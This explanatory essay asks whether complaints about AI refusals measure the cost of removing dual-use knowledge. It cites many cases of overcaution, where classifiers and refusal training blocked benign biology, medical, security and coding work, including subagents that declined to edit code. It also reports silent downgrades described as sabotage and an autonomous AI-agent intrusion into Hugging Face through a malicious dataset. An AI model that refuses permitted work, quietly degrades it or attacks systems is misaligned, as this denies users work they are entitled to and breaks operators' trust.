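# Public complaints about AI refusals as evidence of the cost of removing dual-use knowledge

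## How safety measures can make an AI model less useful to professionals

In September 2026, researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in patient samples. The model refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The researchers published the refusal on bede.im in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), alongside five other models' answers to the same request. Is a complaint like this evidence of what professionals would lose if developers removed hazardous knowledge from a model altogether?

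Dual-use knowledge serves both protective work and attack. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) gives the standard example, virology, where the facts behind a vaccine also make a biological threat easier to create. The same is true of computer security. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* lists penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), vulnerability research and malware analysis as defensive work that relies on attackers' techniques. Developers would like to keep this knowledge from attackers and leave it available to everyone else, but none of their tools is that precise, and the errors affect the people whose legitimate work most closely resembles misuse.

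A developer can apply safety measures to the training data, the model's weights after training, its trained behaviour, or the systems around it. The harmless question "How does Log4Shell work?" can be followed through all four. Log4Shell is a flaw in a widely used Java logging library that became public in December 2021. If an attacker got a certain kind of text into a log entry, the library would fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. Vulnerability scanners now detect the flaw. Anthropic counts questions about historical vulnerabilities as benign in its description of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026.

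### The training data

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Pretraining data filtering removes documents or passages on a hazardous subject from that text before training, so that the model never learns them. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team used a small language model to score every document for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

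A stricter threshold catches more dangerous documents but also more ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects in which Chen and colleagues found that an over-aggressive filter hurt performance. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant loss on benign tests, though they still call it an open question how precisely anyone can target the harmful part of dual-use material. The filter in *Deep Ignorance*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, uses a list of about 6,000 terms and flags any document that contains two of them, which is roughly a tenth of the training data. In the less aggressive version, a classifier then reviews the flagged documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove single words and word fragments instead of whole documents, which preserves more benign ability.

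When a filter removes too much from a model's training data, the user sees no sign of it. If a developer had filtered out too many security write-ups, the model would still answer a question about Log4Shell in its usual tone. It might give a vague paragraph about untrusted input or a confabulation (a fluent, confident and false account of the flaw). It might also answer correctly, if enough news coverage had survived the filter. If the user pasted in the original security advisory, that might supply most of what the model lacked. EleutherAI's filtered models scored close to chance on questions about papers they had never seen, but far better when given the abstracts.

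### The weights after training

Unlearning changes the weights of a finished model, which are the numbers that store what it has learned. One family of methods trains the model to get worse at predicting the text to be forgotten, while continuing ordinary training on text worth keeping. Another method, RMU, changes the weights so that the unwanted subject disrupts the model's internal activity. Filtering and unlearning are both forms of knowledge removal, meaning that the resulting model is supposed to lack the knowledge no matter who asks.

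Unlearning is cheaper than training a new model, but it can also damage knowledge nobody objects to, because that knowledge is entangled with what the developer wants to remove. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answered well but the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answer isn't in the forgotten text. For example, forgetting a bomb recipe that contains the word "mix" might damage the model's answers about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. On subjects adjacent to the forgotten material, up to 75.2% of the test questions drew replies with the lowest score on a ten-point scale, and these replies were typically incomplete or gibberish. On unrelated subjects, the figure reached 98.7%. A separate model had learned to find questions that the unlearned model would answer badly,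 so this second figure shows that holes exist far from the target, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

The model might therefore answer our Log4Shell question incorrectly or in fragments. The user would at least notice the fragments, but they look like a software fault. If the user reports that "the model is broken today," readers can't tell that a safety measure caused the problem.

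### The trained behaviour

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model. After pretraining, the developer trains the model on requests paired with refusals, and the model learns to decline similar requests. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* quotes the familiar refusal, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", and illustrates the weakness of this method with a question about igniting fireworks. The person asking may be preparing a display or building a bomb. A model that can only answer fully or refuse has to guess the purpose from the phrasing. If it wrongly guesses that the purpose is harmful, it turns away a legitimate request, which is called a false refusal.

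Lee and colleagues compared refusal training with unlearning on copies of an open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download and run). They trained one copy to refuse hazardous biology questions and put others through unlearning. When asked benign virology questions, the refusal-trained copy declined 48.2% of them. A copy that had gone through an unlearning method called RMU declined none, but answered only 24.7% correctly, against 34.3% for the original model. The difference in refusals was larger on the hazardous questions, where the refusal-trained copy declined 94.7% and the RMU copy declined 0.4% and got 91.2% wrong. The refusal-trained copy was a simple baseline for a method the team was proposing, so 48.2% is not an estimate for a commercial product. The difference in what users see does carry over, because a virologist can tell when a model has refused to answer but may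 not realize that an unlearned model's answer is wrong.

OpenAI has since adopted a less abrupt style, training its models from GPT-5 onward to give as much help as they safely can. For the fireworks question, GPT-5 declined to give currents and battery types but pointed to the relevant standards and offered a circuit template without numbers. If this training misfired on a question about Log4Shell, the model might describe the flaw in general terms and advise installing the patch, but leave out the detail an engineer needs to write a detection rule. An engineer who already knows the subject might recognise the omission as a safety measure, but a newcomer could easily assume the model had no more information.

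### The systems around the model

The last option is to act outside the model with a safety classifier, a separate system that reads requests or answers and blocks or redirects those it scores as dangerous. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the usual result is a fallback, in which a weaker model answers the request. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that replied, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger one.

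The harm from a classifier misfire depends partly on how the user connects to the model. When a biology classifier fires on Opus 5.5, Anthropic's apps by default pass the request to its predecessor, Opus 5. Programs that connect to the model directly don't do this unless someone has configured it. The bede.im test used OpenRouter, an outside service, which is presumably why the saponin request ended in a flat refusal. Opus 5 was among the five models that did answer, and Quick graded its report at 75%. In Anthropic's own app, the same classifier decision would probably have led to a decent answer from Opus 5, with a label on it.

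Some of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. To let fewer dangerous requests through, it sets its classifiers to also block a "safety margin" that includes a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5. A question about Log4Shell could fall inside it, because a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that mentions of CVEs, the catalogue entries for known software flaws, frequently sent queries to the fallback model. The fallback model would explain such a famous flaw well, so the user would lose little. The switch to a weaker model could matter much more on a hard research problem.

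Developers also monitor accounts. According to OpenAI's help pages, a series of recent requests that look risky can trigger extra checks on everything the account sends to certain models. The user sees a message about "additional safety checks", waits longer, and may then see "This content can't be shown". The Log4Shell answer could therefore be delayed because of what the same person asked the day before.

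Developers try to address this with verified access, which loosens the safeguards for professionals whose identity and purpose they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and only the lowest is open to individuals. Even a verified researcher can still be blocked because of a setting. OpenAI warns customers of its own programme that refusals become rarer only once someone has also switched on the access for that request.

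### Why complaints stand in for measurements

The proxy claim is that professionals would lose a great deal if models lacked dual-use knowledge, because they complain a great deal when models refuse dual-use questions. A related claim is that if professionals don't complain about a model filtered to remove that knowledge, they have lost little from the filtering.

The first version makes some sense. A scientist facing a refusal is, for that moment, in much the same position as one whose model never learned the subject, and the complaint proves that somebody wanted the answer. But the saponin case also shows a weakness in the inference. Since Opus 5 could answer, its more capable successor very likely could too. The complaint is evidence of what Anthropic's classifier blocks, and a data filter would exclude different material.

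People still cite complaints because they are public, cheap and memorable. The saponin comparison cost $4.59 in fees, anyone can read it, and its comment on the refusal ("Soap more dangerous than previously thought?") is easier to remember than a benchmark score. Measuring the effect directly takes much more work, because it requires training at least two models that differ only in their data and comparing them. EleutherAI did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens of text. Few groups outside the large companies can afford that, and the companies disclose little about their filtering. EleutherAI observed in 2025 that some developers reported filtering for safety, but none described the method, the amount of data removed or the measured effect on the model.

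Existing studies often measure the effect only indirectly. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The later study *DETER* (2026) does the same in models of at most about a billion parameters, and cautions that its results may not extend to hazardous capabilities or larger models. Chen and colleagues and EleutherAI come closer to the subject, but they score their models largely on multiple-choice questions, which are much more like an exam than a virologist's daily work.

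### From a safety measure to a public complaint

A safety measure leads to a public complaint only if it changes the model's behavior and a user notices the change, decides what caused it, and posts about it where other people see it. Evidence can be lost or change meaning at each step.

A safety measure may work inconsistently. bede.im describes a week in which Claude refused test questions about the structure of DNA but talked freely about the genomes of disease-causing viruses. A complaint from that week shows how a classifier behaved at the time, and may be out of date after the next adjustment. The measure can also change the model's behaviour only slightly, as when a fallback model answers an easy question about as well as the stronger model would have.

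Users can find it hard to notice when a model gives them a worse answer. When Fable 5 came out, it silently downgraded some requests about advanced AI development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users…*, traces the outcry to a passage in a 319-page safety document. The objections in that article concern the policy, and nobody in it describes noticing a worse answer. Without the document, the affected users might not have known there was anything to complain about.

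The user also has to recognize that a safety measure caused the problem. This was easy in the case of the saponin post, which quotes a notice naming the model's safeguards. Someone who gets a confabulated answer sees no such notice and may attribute the error to ordinary unreliability or a badly worded prompt. Even users who identify the cause correctly can respond without posting about it. They can switch to another model or report the mistaken block through a feedback button, as Anthropic and OpenAI both ask, and neither response leaves a public trace.

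Users differ most in whether their complaints are heard. The critics of Fable 5 included Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, and by the day after the release Anthropic had promised to make the downgrades visible. It also apologised, but it kept the downgrades. A security researcher passed OpenAI's identity check for verified access but still got a message that the account might be ineligible. The researcher posted about the problem on OpenAI's forum under the title *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. According to the researcher, OpenAI's support staff replied that there was nothing they could do.

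## What security researchers, scientists and physicians have complained about

Two Anthropic releases drew much of the criticism in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April with new cybersecurity blocks, and Fable 5 followed on June 9 with much broader blocks that also covered biology. Patro (2026) recounts in *Fable is not a useful model* that the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 on June 12, and that Anthropic withdrew it until negotiations ended a couple of weeks later. The complaints from launch week are therefore based on about three days of use. At that time, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, the fallback model before Opus 5.

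### Security researchers

One of the April blocks interrupted a question about git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code. Git can automatically run scripts, called hooks, at set moments, such as just before it saves a change. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for interesting patterns in git's new options for configuring hooks. Claude Code returned an error message that cited "restrictions on violative cyber content" and linked to the application form for the Cyber Verification Program.

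The block has some justification, since an attacker can use a hook to run code on a developer's machine. But reading about a new configuration option is very routine security work. Helton could at least tell from the message which kind of rule had caused the block and where to ask for an exception.

Other users reported their blocks on GitHub, where developers file reports of software faults. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, a brief that refers readers to fuller coverage by The Register, cites more than 30 reports in April 2026 that Claude Code had treated seemingly benign content as a violation of Anthropic's usage policy. Such reports had risen steeply since October 2025. The flagged material included ordinary conversations about software development, cybersecurity teaching materials, prompts in Russian, and work in computational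 structural biology, which models the shapes of molecules such as proteins.

Thirty reports in a month is a small number for a widely used product, though most people who hit a block won't file an issue. The rise could mean that the classifier had become stricter or that more people were using Claude Code. Telling which would require knowing how many requests Claude Code handled each month and how many of them it blocked.

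Some of April's refusals may not have come from a safety classifier. Rentier Digital's blog post *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* describes cases in which a subagent (a helper that Claude Code starts for part of a job) read a few files, then stopped and politely reported that a system instruction told it not to augment the code. The blogger blames three sentences that Anthropic inserts whenever the model reads a file, and puts the number of issues in the hundreds. SC Media's count is far lower, so the two counts probably cover different things.

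One blogger's diagnosis is weak evidence, but the subagents' reports do cite an instruction, whereas the classifier block Helton ran into produced an error message. If the blogger is right, people were mistaking the effect of a badly worded instruction for a safety refusal. Removing dual-use knowledge from the model would neither cause nor fix that problem.

When Fable 5 came out in June, the complaints became more sweeping. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reproduces an anonymous Reddit post in which a user complained that "every one of my questions are getting flagged down to 4.8." The user quoted a notice saying that the model's safety measures had "flagged something in this session" and that this sometimes happened with safe content. The user said the work was software security research and had nothing to do with offensive security, the part of the field that practises attacks.

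The Reddit post gives no example of a blocked question, so a reader can't tell whether these were false refusals. Software security research can mean looking for flaws in one's own program or in somebody else's, and Anthropic treats these differently. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, the rules Anthropic published for its later models, leaves several kinds of work open to every user, including secure code review, patching known issues, sorting through security alerts and finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code. For other work, such as malware analysis, it directs professionals to Anthropic's verification programme.

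The practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said that, besides mentions of CVEs, the phrase "impact analysis" (working out what a flaw could affect) often sent a request to Opus 4.8. In testing, the practitioner found a significantly higher false-positive rate than the roughly 5% that Anthropic had supposedly reported.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Anthropic, because the company's figure measured something else. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's statement that the safeguard affected fewer than 5% of sessions. This is a share of all users' sessions, and most users don't ask about security or biology. The figure could be correct even if someone who works on vulnerabilities all day saw a fallback in most sessions, and that person would still have reason to complain.

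Complaints about security work continued with later models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports that users found that Opus 5.5 blocked reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions from its finished form. Malware analysts do this in their work, and people also do it to copy games. Anthropic had just introduced limits against copying games, so a blocked user might reasonably wonder whether the company was worried about cyberattacks or copyright.

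### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most detailed complaint from the security field came from Hugging Face during an emergency. The company runs a website where developers publish open-weight models and datasets, and in July 2026 it discovered that an intruder had broken into part of its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, which carried out many thousands of actions from many short-lived computing environments.

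The intruder got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face's servers processed datasets to run the attacker's code on one of the servers. From there the intruder took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud systems, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. When it published its account on July 16, it was still checking whether the intruder had obtained customer or partner data.

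Language models had already helped with detection by picking out real warnings from routine security alerts. The company then wanted to use them to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It needed a timeline, a list of the credentials the intruder had touched, and a set of indicators of compromise, which are traces that let defenders recognise the same attacker elsewhere. It also had to separate real damage from decoys the intruder had left.

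Hugging Face first tried leading models from commercial providers. For the analysis, it had to send them large amounts of the attacker's material, including real attack commands, exploit payloads (the code that an attacker runs through a flaw) and traces of the channels the intruder used to control the compromised machines. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, in the company's view, they couldn't distinguish someone responding to an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Analysis that would usually have taken days took hours, and the attack data, including stolen credentials, stayed on the company's systems.

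The company pointed out that the attacker was not bound by any usage policy, while its own investigators were blocked. It advised other defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an incident. But it added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," and told the providers about its experience.

This is much better evidence than an angry post, because a named organisation had a concrete task, failed with one set of models and succeeded with another. But Hugging Face didn't name the providers, reproduce their messages or report how much time it lost to the blocks. It also didn't say whether it had applied for verified access, which might have helped, though an application during an attack could easily have come too late.

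The case also bears on knowledge removal, though not very directly. GLM-5.2 must have used a good deal of knowledge about attacks to sort real damage from decoys, and a model without that knowledge might have done this badly. But the log contained the commands and payloads, so the model didn't have to recall them. The log might have helped a filtered model too, much as paper abstracts helped EleutherAI's filtered model, but nobody ran that comparison.

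Not every victim of an attack could do what Hugging Face did. One reader commenting under the disclosure pointed out that the company has graphics processors to spare and asked what smaller organisations should do. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs at a modest cost on four Sparks, which are small desktop machines from Nvidia.

### Biologists

Anthropic deliberately released Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked," as it acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026). The company's tests indicated that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. A more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic started with a crude one and accepted that it would frustrate legitimate users.

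Silicon Canals reports that in tests by The Verge and Business Insider, the question "What are mitochondria" went to Opus 4.8, as did questions about mRNA vaccines, prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease) and the basic mechanisms of cancer. *Anthropic's Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a 'Permanent Underclass'* (Wright, 2026) reports that users had begun posting similar examples almost immediately after the release. One of them, who posts on X as Crémieux, complained that Fable wouldn't answer even basic biology questions.

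These examples show how broad the classifier was, but they provide little evidence of what anyone lost. Opus 4.8 can explain mitochondria, and the people asking mostly wanted to see whether the filter would trigger.

Silicon Canals relays a report from a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, that the classifier fired on practically the first turn of new Claude Code sessions, even when the only input was "Hello." This looks like a malfunction, but the classifiers also read files and stored memory, so text about infections on the researcher's machine may have triggered the block.

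Something similar probably happened to Rob Patro, whose lab writes genomics software. Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that estimates how active each gene is from RNA sequencing data. He wanted to rewrite it from C++ into Rust, a newer programming language, and had already converted several of the lab's other programs, mostly with the help of Anthropic's Opus models. When Fable 5 came out, he wrote a detailed description of the job, including instructions for implementation and testing, and submitted it in a mode where the model only draws up a plan. Fable immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8.

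The task was software engineering, and converting a program from one language to another requires little knowledge of biology. The description was presumably full of biological terms because the program is. Patro called this first failure "understandable; but not really" and concluded that Fable wasn't a useful model for research-level computer science. The lab eventually completed the rewrite, and the new version soon did more than the old one. His loss was therefore the time he had spent on the description and whatever advantage Fable would have had over the tools he used instead.

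Anthropic's August update rewrote the rules used to train its biology classifier and reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Questions about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology became much more likely to reach Fable. But people kept joking about the refusals, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an observer who joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made."

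The update did much less for working biologists. Anthropic continued to send virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to Opus 5, and admitted that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development." This admission is stronger than most of the complaints, and Anthropic had the least reason to exaggerate the problem. The update also separates two groups that the complaints treat as one. A student whose question about mitochondria was blocked in June had run into an error that Anthropic intended to fix, while a virologist had run into a restriction that it intended to keep until it could offer trusted access.

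By November, biologists still expected the restriction to affect their work. *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2* (Turner, 2026) describes how the newer model built a small web application that turns a sentence into DNA, breaks it into short reads with errors, and reassembles it. The model did this from a single prompt in about 15 minutes, and no safeguard interfered. Turner still warned readers, "Doing any real bio work you'll likely hit a guardrail." He gave no example of a block, so his warning rests on reputation or earlier experience. That expectation may be enough to make biologists take their work elsewhere without trying the model.

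Biologists have made the same complaint about OpenAI. An academic describes, in the company forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, leaving Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, working overnight on a research task before an August deadline. Codex stopped and displayed a notice that the content couldn't be shown, that OpenAI takes special care with biological research that could pose security risks, and that eligible researchers could apply for Trusted Access. The academic asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same notice.

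The academic uses OpenAI's tools for genomics, teaching, scientific writing and planning laboratory work, but didn't say what the blocked task was. About a year earlier, the academic had complained that OpenAI was blocking legitimate laboratory protocols because they contained "actionable steps." In the post, the academic also argues that an access programme favours researchers at well-connected institutions, and that this is especially hard on scientists in Brazil and other countries where equipment, software and reagents are already scarce.

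The replies support the point about access. A virologist in Taiwan can't join the programme because the university has no budget for an institutional account, so the virologist pays for a personal one. The virologist is also the only person in the thread to give the exact question OpenAI blocked, which asked whether the acidity inside cells changes during an enterovirus infection. Another researcher couldn't get help with the spelling of a finished manuscript and was turned down for access as an individual. A doctoral student in immunology in the United States, who had already submitted identification, proposed that OpenAI verify individuals once a year through background checks, transcripts and published papers.

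All of these people are anonymous, and nobody has checked their credentials or their accounts of what they asked. That matters for the manuscript complaint. Correcting spelling is harmless, but the model has to read and reproduce the text, and readers can't tell from the post what the text was about. The question about acidity is easier to judge. It concerns the basic biology of infection, and a reader can see why a virologist would ask it and why a sensitive classifier would flag it.

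A vaccine researcher in Nigeria compared AI models more systematically. After a resurgence of Lassa fever, a viral disease endemic there, the federal government called on scientists to develop vaccines. The researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek how to choose viral sequences for a computational vaccine study. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their answers, while DeepSeek gave substantially more help. The researcher then used DeepSeek to design the vaccine components and was ready to evaluate them.

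The researcher accepted that safeguards are necessary and asked what a refusal achieves if another model will answer. One person's account of three conversations can't settle that question. It also doesn't show that DeepSeek's design was good, because the design had not yet been evaluated. A scientist may reasonably prefer a fuller answer, but a fuller answer can also contain more mistakes.

### Physicians and medical questions

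Much of the public evidence on medicine comes from people who weren't treating patients. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the database software Redis, objected that Fable 5's filters were so sensitive that they often blocked even medical questions. He called Anthropic's approach "deeply wrong" in a post on X that Reece (2026) reproduced two days after the model's release. The quoted passage doesn't identify a specific medical question, and Sanfilippo was equally angry about limits on AI research.

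Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a journalist asking Fable 5 to explain the different types of cancer and how misinformation about cancer spreads online. Claude switched to Opus 4.8 before responding. According to the notice, Fable 5's safety measures "flag messages on most cybersecurity or biology topics" and might also flag safe content. The second question concerns how people behave online and has little to do with biology, so the word "cancer" alone may have triggered the classifier.

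Adiniaev and colleagues at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston, entered 500 common health questions into Fable 5 during its first days. Nearly half went to the fallback model, and words such as "cancer" and "survive" were among the strongest predictors of this. Members of the public type these questions into search engines, so the study is better evidence about patients than about doctors, who ask different things and phrase them differently.

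The most direct statement about doctors comes from the developer, Anthropic, which promised when it announced its August update that healthcare professionals would "receive more support from Fable 5 on clinical tasks." The company was conceding that its earlier classifier had interfered with clinical work, although it didn't describe the tasks or estimate how many clinicians were affected.

The update was supposed to let clinical tasks through more often, but Anthropic still sends toxicology questions to a weaker model. This could matter in an emergency department, where treating a poisoning is a clinical task that involves toxicology. The announcement doesn't explain how the classifier should handle such a case. If the question went to the weaker model, Opus 5, the physician would still get an answer, which may well be good enough for a standard overdose.

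This evidence shows that the filters caught medical questions in large numbers and that Anthropic knew clinicians were among those affected. It doesn't include a physician's account of a specific patient, the question asked and the blocked answer. It also doesn't establish how often doctors were blocked, or whether any patient's care was worse as a result.

### Visible blocks and assumed knowledge

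Nearly all of the complaints describe a visible block. The user knew at once that something had intervened, and usually knew that it was a safety measure. Helton got an error message, the academic on OpenAI's forum got a notice, and Business Insider's reporter saw Claude display a message about the switch to another model.

Hardly anyone complained that the model didn't know enough, and many users assumed that it did. The immunology student in the forum thread considered GPT Pro better than its competitors at understanding and following instructions, and was frustrated for that reason: "I am simply limited for half of my work." Patro wanted Fable for his rewrite because he hoped it would be better than the Opus models, which had already served him well. These users are asking a company to let them use an ability they believe the model has. They may be wrong, because a user who never sees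 the blocked answer can't know whether it would have been correct.

Some of the losses they describe also come from the interruption. Constantin mentions sessions that stopped in the middle of a task. Wright points out that a request Fable wrongly refused still used tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, at twice the price of Opus 4.8. A diabetes researcher in the forum thread complained that OpenAI's model Astra paused for extra thought at every turn, and blamed a slow second classifier. A model trained without the dangerous material wouldn't need to stop, switch or run an extra check to keep that material from the user, but it would answer some questions badly. Adding up the complaints about delays and lost work therefore overstates the disruption that removing knowledge would cause, and may miss the bad answers entirely.

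Several of the dissatisfied users switched to another developer's model or planned to. Hugging Face moved its analysis to GLM-5.2, the vaccine researcher moved to DeepSeek, and the diabetes researcher planned to return to Claude, even though biologists were complaining about Claude at the same time. Hugging Face and the vaccine researcher got their work done because the models they switched to had the relevant knowledge and did not refuse. Their complaints are good evidence that the knowledge was useful to them, at least in combination with what they supplied, but weaker evidence of how much a professional loses when one company restricts one model.

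The clearest exceptions to the pattern of visible blocks concern AI research. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers called Fable 5's silent downgrades "secret sabotage." Pietro Schirano, who has worked for Anthropic as a contract engineer, made a similar accusation in November, warning that Claude models used for machine learning research will "try to sabotage the work at every stage." He had become so frustrated that he built a tool to send such work to other companies' models.

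Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, also reports the reply of Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, who denied that the company degrades answers about AI research when the model is in use. He added that for Fable 5.2 "we limited some AI research skills in training, like kernel work." Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on graphics processors. If that limit explains what Schirano noticed, he mistook a gap in the model's abilities for deliberate obstruction. Schirano said Claude would admit to a mistake when challenged but never explain it.

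## How to tell a refusal from missing knowledge

Schirano took Claude's poor machine learning work for obstruction, but a gap in the model's abilities could have looked the same to him.

"The model wouldn't help" can mean several things. A safety classifier may have stopped the request, or the model may have declined because of its refusal training. The software around the model may have inserted a badly worded instruction, as Rentier Digital's blogger suspected in April. An approved security team can stay blocked because its administrator never turned on the access. Or the model may lack the knowledge to answer, which is the only one of these causes that resembles the effect of knowledge removal.

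### Signs and causes

Users can often narrow down the cause from what appears on the screen and a few simple checks. The table compares what to expect from a classifier, refusal training and a gap in the model's knowledge.

| Sign | Safety classifier | Refusal training | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice cites a policy | Usual | Rare, because the model declines in its own words | No |
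| Another model takes over | Usual in Anthropic's apps | No | No |
| The same question gets a good answer on another day | Common after the developer adjusts the classifier | Possible, because replies vary | Rare, and mostly luck |
| The same model answers once the account is verified | Usual | Often little change | No change |
| Answers are wrong or vague however the user puts the question | No | Sometimes vague, seldom wrong | Usual |
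| Answers improve greatly when the user pastes in the relevant document | Little change, and the document may trigger a block | Little change | Usual |

The wording of a reply helps show whether it came from a classifier or from refusal training. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two replies that an ordinary user might get to the same request for a demonstration exploit. One is a notice that begins "This chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk" and includes an invitation to apply for verified access. In the other, the model itself declines to write the exploit and offers a version scanner or detection rules instead. Neither reply shows whether GPT-5.5 could have written the exploit.

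A good answer on another day is weaker evidence, because a language model's output is partly random and a second attempt can succeed by luck. It counts for more if the developer changed the safeguards in between. Anthropic's August update let more textbook biology through to Fable 5 by changing the classifier, so the model presumably already contained the information about mitochondria.

Vague answers are the hardest to interpret, since a model may omit dangerous details because it was trained to or because it lacks the knowledge. Comparing several answers helps. If a model explains the background accurately and becomes vague only at the risky step, it is probably following its training. If it also gets harmless details wrong, it probably lacks the knowledge.

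Supplying a document can help show whether a model is refusing or lacks the knowledge, as abstracts did for EleutherAI's filtered models. But almost any model does better when given the source, so only a large improvement suggests missing knowledge. When a classifier is causing the refusal, the document can make another refusal more likely, as Hugging Face's attack data apparently did.

### Two complaints worked through

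Helton asked Claude Code about git hooks and got an error message that named a rule, which points to a classifier. Claude Code gave no answer, so there were no errors or vague statements to suggest missing knowledge. Anthropic offered its Cyber Verification Program for Opus 4.7, the model that had arrived with the new blocks. If Helton had joined and the same question had then gone through, that would have confirmed that a classifier had blocked it.

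The block doesn't show how good the answer would have been. The git options were new, and if they appeared after Anthropic collected the model's training data, Opus 4.7 would have had to get them from the documentation. A block can hide a gap in the model's knowledge because the classifier fires before anyone can find the gap.

Schirano complained of bad work with no policy notice. Wrong answers without a notice suggest missing ability, which is consistent with Anthropic's account of Fable 5.2's training. However, Anthropic has used silent downgrades, so the lack of a notice is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

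Success with another company's model doesn't show why Claude did poorly, because that model differs from Claude in both knowledge and safeguards. A better test would be to give Claude a good manual on kernels, the low-level programs involved, and see whether its work improved. That test could also mislead, because writing fast kernels takes skill and a manual mostly supplies facts. Missing ability is still the more likely explanation if his tasks required the skills Anthropic had limited.

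### Verified access as the strongest test

The ideal test of whether a model has a piece of knowledge is to remove the safeguards and repeat the question without changing the model. Verified access does roughly this for professionals who pass the checks. If the model then answers well, the knowledge was there, and the earlier complaint was about the effect of a policy.

OpenAI's example request illustrates the test. It involved CVE-2025-55182, a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and its stated purpose was to check that a fix worked. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 got the notice or the polite refusal. The same model gave a user verified under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for security professionals, a vulnerable test server, an exploit to run against it, and documentation that included ways to reduce the risk.

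The request contained links to the flaw's catalogue entry and to React's own announcement, so GPT-5.5 may have read some of what it needed there. The comparison therefore shows that the model could do the job, but not that it had learned about this flaw in training.

Anthropic made much the same comparison on a larger scale when it launched Fable 5. On the same day, it gave a small group of defenders Mythos 5, which it describes as "the same underlying model as Fable 5" with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. But when it tested Fable 5 on cyberattack tasks, in a mode that blocked dangerous requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress. Someone who saw only that score could have concluded that Fable 5 knew nothing about attacking computers.

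The biology complaints look similar. Biologists who found Fable 5 useless in June were reporting the effect of a classifier, because the model had the same underlying ability as Mythos 5. While Fable 5 was sending basic biology questions to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's scientists were using Mythos 5 to design proteins that might serve as drugs. With specialist software but no human help, Mythos 5 chose where on a target the protein should bind, ran the design tools and recovered from its failures. It produced strong candidates for nine of the 14 targets.

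Biologists still lost something when their questions went to Opus 4.8 instead of Mythos 5. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time, which gives some idea of the loss. But a company can restore this ability for chosen researchers by lifting the safeguard, and Anthropic planned to do so for a small number of them. If Anthropic had removed the knowledge before training, it could not have restored the ability this way, and its own protein designers would have lost it too.

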